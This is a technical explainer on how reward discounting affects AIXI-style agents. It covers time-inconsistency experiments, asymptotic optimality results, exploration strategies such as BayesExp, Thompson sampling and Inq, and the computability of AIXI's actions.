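The planner used the same kind of tree search as Monte-Carlo AIXI. It looked 10 cycles ahead with 10,000 simulations per decision for the geometric and hyperbolic discounts, and 7 cycles ahead with 100,000 simulations per decision for the power discount. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one cycle earlier.

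| Discount | Settings | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | $\gamma = 0.5$ | switched between both behaviours | 0 |
| Geometric | $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 1.0 | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 1.6 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa = 1.8$ | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ from 2.0 to 3.0 | 33,000 | 0 |
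| Power | $k^{-1.01}$ | 15,412 | 0 |

With geometric discounting, the agent prefers the small reward if $\gamma$ is low and the large one if it is high, as expected. A $\gamma$ of 1.0 was possible only because the search stopped after 10 cycles. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at 0.5 to a small difference in value between the two courses. By their formulas, the large reward is worth about 31 and six small ones together about 8, so the relative difference is not small. But the search divides all values by 10,000 (its depth of 10 cycles times the largest single reward of 1000), which reduces the difference to only 0.002.

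With the power discount, the agent took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then began to alternate, and finally always moved along the chain. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to a growing effective horizon, but an agent that planned exactly would move along the chain from the start. In cycle 1 the large reward, due in cycle 6, has a weight of $6^{-1.01} = 0.16$ and is worth 164, while six small rewards are worth less than 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the agent's effective horizon is about $10^{30}$ times its age, so the horizon can hardly have been too short in the first 100 cycles.

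The search is the more likely cause. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and the size of this bonus does not depend on the cycle number. By cycle 100 the weights have fallen to about one per cent of their initial size, so the bonus is much larger relative to the weighted rewards, and the search tries the long route more often.

The hyperbolic discount weights a reward by $1/(1+\kappa j)$, where $j$ is the number of cycles until it arrives. A larger $\kappa$ means steeper discounting and should make the agent less patient, but the agent became more patient as $\kappa$ increased. Under the printed formula, the large reward is worth more than nine times as much as six small ones for every $\kappa$ in the experiment. These results, too, seem to be due more to the search than to the discount.

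The run with $\kappa = 1.8$ still illustrates inconsistency well. In every cycle the agent planned to take the small reward once more and set off along the chain in the next cycle, but it never set off. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. Exact planning with their numbers would not produce it, because setting off at once is worth 100 and waiting one cycle is worth 4 + 85 = 89. If the small reward were 20 instead of 4, waiting one cycle would be the best plan within a 10-cycle search, and an exact planner would postpone the journey forever.

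### Current practice

Quadratic discounting has not become the standard, even in papers that Hutter has co-written. One of these, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), starts from the general setting of the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) and extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions. It discounts geometrically with a constant $\gamma$ and gives no reason for doing so. Another, by Genewein and colleagues, requires a discounting scheme but does not recommend one.

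Kim and Lee also assume a geometric discount without arguing for it, and treat other discounts in an appendix. A constant $\gamma$ is convenient for their agent, which predicts its reward over a fixed number of cycles $H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a window of 459 cycles covers 99 per cent of the remaining weight at every age. The same coverage with quadratic weights would require a window 99 times the agent's age, so any fixed $H$ would eventually be too short.

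## How the horizon limits what AIXI can learn and what can be computed

An agent with a longer effective horizon has to predict further ahead, and it may have to explore for longer before it benefits from a discovery. The choice of discount therefore affects whether the agent can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment and how closely a computer could approximate AIXI's choices.

### Guarantees about the long run

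Let the shortfall in cycle $k$ be the gap between the best discounted value still attainable and the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$:

$$\delta_k = V^{*}_{\mu}(z_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(z_{<k})$$

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two guarantees for a class of environments. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. An older notion, self-optimizing, is stricter than both because it requires that the shortfall tends to zero on every history, including those that a different policy produced.

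Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0 in each cycle, and picks 0 in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If $\gamma = 0.95$, each mistake lowers its value at that moment by 0.05. The shortfall keeps returning to at least 0.05, so the agent is not strongly optimal, but it is weakly optimal because its average shortfall tends to zero.

These guarantees compare the agent's performance only with the best still achievable. An agent that destroys all its chances of later reward in cycle 1 satisfies both the strong and the weak version, because no policy could do better from then on. An agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles satisfies them trivially, because no reward after cycle $m$ counts.

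### Growing horizons in Markov environments

Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments, then so is the Bayesian agent, which maximises expected value under a weighted mixture of that class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a short proof. The Bayesian agent has the highest average value across the mixture, so its average shortfall from the optimal value can't exceed that of any other policy. If another policy's shortfall vanishes in every environment, the Bayesian agent's average shortfall vanishes too. Since the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, the shortfall there must also vanish.

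Hutter applied this to ergodic Markov environments, which have finitely many states that the agent keeps returning to whatever it does. A suitable comparison policy ignores its history, explores the whole environment from scratch and then acts on what it has found. Suppose the exploration takes 1000 cycles. With quadratic weights, those cycles account for half of the remaining weight at age 1000, but only 0.1 per cent at age one million. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they account for more than 99.99 per cent at every age. The argument therefore works if the effective horizon grows without bound, but fails for geometric discounting.

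A geometric agent really can get stuck. Suppose it faces the earlier choice between a known option that pays 0.6 per cycle and an untried one that always pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise always pays 0. With geometric weights, one trial is worth $p + (1-p)\cdot 0.6\gamma$. This is more than 0.6 exactly when

$$p > \frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\,\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.95$ the threshold is 0.07. If $p = 0.05$, the trial is worth 0.5915, so the agent stays with the known option. Because it learns nothing from this, it faces the same comparison in the next cycle and never tries the other option. If that option gives a reward of 1, the agent forgoes 0.4 of reward in every cycle.

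An agent with quadratic weights postpones the trial but eventually makes it. In cycle $k$ the present reward has a share $1/(k+1)$ of the remaining weight, so the loss from a failed trial shrinks as the agent ages. From cycle 28 on, making the trial is better than never making it, but the agent waits until cycle 55 or 56 (the two are equally good) because the loss from a failure keeps shrinking. For $p = 0.01$ it waits until cycle 295 or 296.

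Hutter's result does not carry over to AIXI, because it requires a mixture of only ergodic environments. AIXI's mixture also includes environments with traps, and an unfavourable reference machine can give most of the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from a mediocre policy. Leike points out that AIXI may then stay with any option that gives some reward, and may predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. In sequence prediction, the shortest horizon avoids this problem, because an agent that counts only the next reward ignores later punishment and guesses the more probable bit.

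### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and published a fuller treatment as *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). In Leike's version of the proof, the agent has two actions, staying and exploring. Staying pays 1/2. Exploring in cycle $t$ leads through $n$ cycles of zero reward and back to the start, where $n$ is the number of cycles after which at most a share $1/t$ of the discount weight remains. For $t = 100$, this is 459 cycles if $\gamma = 0.99$ and 9,900 cycles with quadratic weights. The proof then has four steps:

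1. The environment is deterministic, so it predicts every response correctly and its weight never falls below the initial weight $w$. Staying forever is worth 1/2 there. At the start state, AIXI's estimate of the best attainable value is therefore never below $w/2$.
2. If AIXI explores in cycle $t$, the value it actually obtains from that point is at most $1/t$.
3. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the value it obtains. If it explored infinitely often, the estimate would eventually fall below $w/2$, which contradicts step 1. AIXI must therefore stop exploring by some cycle $t_0$.
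4. A second environment behaves identically until $t_0$, but from then on exploring pays 1 in every cycle. AIXI never notices the difference. It keeps earning 1/2, and its shortfall is 1/2 in every later cycle.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". A longer horizon does not prevent it, because the environment's program calculates $n$ from the agent's discount and makes the agent give up correspondingly more reward to explore. This calculation requires a computable discount, so the construction does not cover Hutter's universal discount.

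AIXI's behaviour in this environment is defensible. Exploring would forfeit almost the entire 1/2, so it is worthwhile only if the agent gives the reward of 1 a probability of about one half or more. Nothing in the agent's experience supports such a belief, and Orseau himself describes the behaviour as "still the most rational one". However, the theorem shows that maximising expected reward under the mixture does not ensure that the agent eventually finds the best policy.

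### Exploring for a whole horizon

To detect such changes, an agent has to keep exploring, each time for long enough to cover its effective horizon. Lattimore and Hutter show that, with geometric discounting, an agent can do this and still be weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their agent goes through a list of these environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. In cycle $k$, it also has a $1/k$ probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ cycles.

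The bursts keep occurring forever, because the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. In cycle 1000 the chance of being in a burst is at most about 0.7 per cent. The bursts eventually become longer than any constant horizon, but this can take a very long time. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a burst covers 99 per cent of the remaining weight only from about cycle $10^{199}$, if the logarithm is natural.

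For quadratic weights, which Hutter had recommended in 2006, they prove that no such agent exists. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 1/4. A second environment is identical up to some cycle $T$, but after that, choosing "down" in every cycle from some later cycle $t$ to cycle $2t$ raises the reward for "down" to 1. Always choosing "down" is then worth at least 5/8, while an agent that never completes such a stretch gets at most 1/2. Since the change could come at any time, the agent would have to complete these stretches again and again. But in the first environment, each stretch lowers the average value over the first $2t$ cycles by at least 1/64, so the average shortfall can't tend to zero.

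The difficulty comes from a horizon as long as the agent's age, because exploring for a whole horizon then takes up a fixed share of the agent's life. Markov environments, on the other hand, call for a horizon that grows without bound. A horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age satisfies both demands. Leike's example is the subgeometric discount

$$\gamma_k = \frac{e^{-\sqrt{k}}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

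This discount gives an effective horizon of about $1.4\sqrt{k}$ cycles at cycle $k$, which is 14 cycles at cycle 100 and 1,400 at cycle one million. With such a discount, BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore proposed in 2013, is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. BayesExp acts like AIXI unless some policy is expected to yield more than a set amount of information about the environment. It then follows that policy for a whole effective horizon.

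Leike also connects slow horizon growth with the undiscounted total reward in AIXI's original formula. Suppose an agent's expected shortfall tends to zero and mistakes in its environment become easier to repair over time. Suppose also that the weights never increase and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Then the agent's loss of undiscounted reward per cycle relative to the best policy tends to zero. A growing horizon helps by leaving more time to recover from mistakes. With a constant horizon, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery.

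### Random exploration

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for every computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Once such a policy has stopped exploring for whole horizons, an environment can change without the agent finding out. A random policy can avoid this by exploring infinitely often with a probability that tends to zero, for example by exploring in cycle $k$ with probability $1/k$.

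Thompson sampling is the simplest example. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero for every discount he considers, including the quadratic one. The agent is still not strongly optimal, because it can make serious mistakes infinitely often if they become less and less likely.

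Such a guarantee can require an agent to give up a lot of reward. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1000 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. Leike estimates that over 1000 cycles, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the 0.999 option and earns 1 less in total than if it had always chosen the best option, while Thompson sampling earns about 500 less because it searches for that option.

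Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieve strong optimality for bounded horizons. A horizon is bounded in their sense if, for any share of the discount weight, one fixed number of cycles covers all but that share at every age. Geometric discounting meets this condition and quadratic discounting does not. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it, but for an expedition of $m$ steps the probability never exceeds

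$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Inq decides at each step whether to explore, so a ten-step expedition requires ten separate decisions to continue, each with a probability of at most 1/1100. Committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value collapse infinitely often. Inq can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment is the true one, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. Its predictions become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of cycles.

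The last step of the proof relies on the horizon being bounded. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent may need to predict over longer and longer periods before it has learned to do so. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but leave the question open.

| Discount | Effective horizon | Bayesian agent with only ergodic Markov environments in its mixture | Weakly optimal agent for all computable environments | Strongly optimal agent for all computable environments |
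|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | constant | can stay with an inferior option | exists | exists, if it acts at random |
| Subgeometric | grows like $\sqrt{k}$ | strongly optimal | exists | open |
| Quadratic | grows like $k$ | strongly optimal | no deterministic one | open |

In experiments with a simplified Inq, Cohen and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and a search only 6 cycles deep. The agents looked for a cell that dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling on a 20×20 grid. They attribute the difference to the short search. When the Thompson agent draws an environment whose reward is more than 6 cycles away, its search cannot find the reward and it moves at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have an incentive to visit new cells.

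According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), exploration guided by expected information is one of the few known methods that work in general environments. It has a serious drawback in environments with traps. Leike notes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to test every trap, because one of them might hide a large reward. So an agent either gets caught or is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI stops exploring early, which may keep it out of some of these traps.

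### Approximating AIXI's actions

Hutter wrote in 2009 that AIXI's actions are limit-computable for any finite lifetime $m$. A function is computable if a program can print its value and stop. It is limit-computable if a program can print a series of guesses that changes only finitely often and ends on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell which change was the last. Logicians rank functions by difficulty, with computable functions on the first level and limit-computable ones on the second. For the harder functions on the third level, producing such a series of guesses requires a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do.

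AIXI's actions are not computable, whether its horizon is finite or infinite. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this by contradiction. If they were computable, there would be a program that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts like AIXI and a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But its expected reward for deviating would be at least the weight of this program in the mixture, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

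For any fixed lifetime $m$, AIXI's actions are trivially computable, because some program contains the finite table of them, even if no one can identify that program. The meaningful question is whether a single program can take $m$ as input and produce the right actions for every lifetime.

A computer can approximate the value of an action by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weighted rewards. The estimates converge to the right values, so if one action is better than another, its estimate eventually stays higher. But if the two are exactly equal, either estimate may be slightly ahead at any point, and the computer's guess about which is better may keep changing forever. A rule for breaking ties doesn't help, because the computer would first have to detect the tie.

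Whether two actions tie can depend on a very hard question. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 forever. The outcome of the other depends on a random number $i$, and a program searches for two primes above $i$ that differ by 2. If it finds them, the action gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise the agent receives nothing. The two actions are equally good only if the search succeeds for every $i$, which means that there are infinitely many such pairs. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the second action, its choice shows whether this is true. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that contains all questions of this form and prove that the optimal policy for it is not limit-computable.

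The bounds are looser for AIXI itself with a finite lifetime. Its exact actions are not computable and belong to the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy at most, which leaves open whether they are limit-computable.

An agent that accepts any action within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids the difficulty. The computer can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by a fixed margin. Because the estimates converge, the choice changes only finitely often. Near-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime is therefore limit-computable.

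### Infinite horizons and survival

With an infinite horizon, the result depends on how one treats programs that stop producing output. The iterative definition of value extends AIXI's one-line formula by letting the endpoint $m$ go to infinity, so a reward counts only if the interaction never ends.

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 in each cycle as long as a series of checks succeeds, and stops printing after the first failure. The iterative definition assigns a value of 1 if no check ever fails, but 0 if one fails, even after a billion cycles. No finite number of checks can rule out a later failure, so even a rough estimate of the value depends on the infinite future, although discounting was meant to make the distant future unimportant. Under this definition, even near-optimal AIXI is not limit-computable on some reference machines.

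*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) instead uses the recursive definition, which also counts rewards received before an ending. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the program in the example has a value of 1 if it never stops and 0.99 if it stops after 459 cycles, so events after that point can change the value by at most 0.01. Since rewards are non-negative, adding later cycles and more programs can only raise the weighted sum of rewards. A computer can therefore approximate this sum from below, and near-optimal AIXI is limit-computable even with an infinite horizon. The result holds for any discount that a program can approximate from below, including the universal discount.

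The table compares the definitions. An entry such as "third level" is an upper bound.

| Agent | Horizon | Exact best actions | Actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIμ, computable discount | finite or infinite | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | finite | third level | limit-computable |
| AIXI, iterative value | infinite, discounted | fourth level | third level, and not limit-computable on some machines |
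| AIXI, recursive value | finite or infinite | third level | limit-computable |

Under the recursive definition, a finite lifetime has no advantage in these bounds. Wyeth and Hutter added in 2025 that a computer can approximate the recursive value from below if rewards are non-negative and can be 0. They point out that this approximation generally fails if rewards can be negative, and that it does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit-computability.

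Leike and Hutter also construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Limit-computability is the best possible here, because any computable policy fails in an environment that always rewards the opposite action. The horizon again has to grow more slowly than the agent's age, which is true of geometric discounting but not power discounting. The agent also needs a finite endpoint in each cycle for its exploration, because the approximation from below does not work for expected information, which, unlike the sum of non-negative rewards, need not increase as the horizon gets longer.
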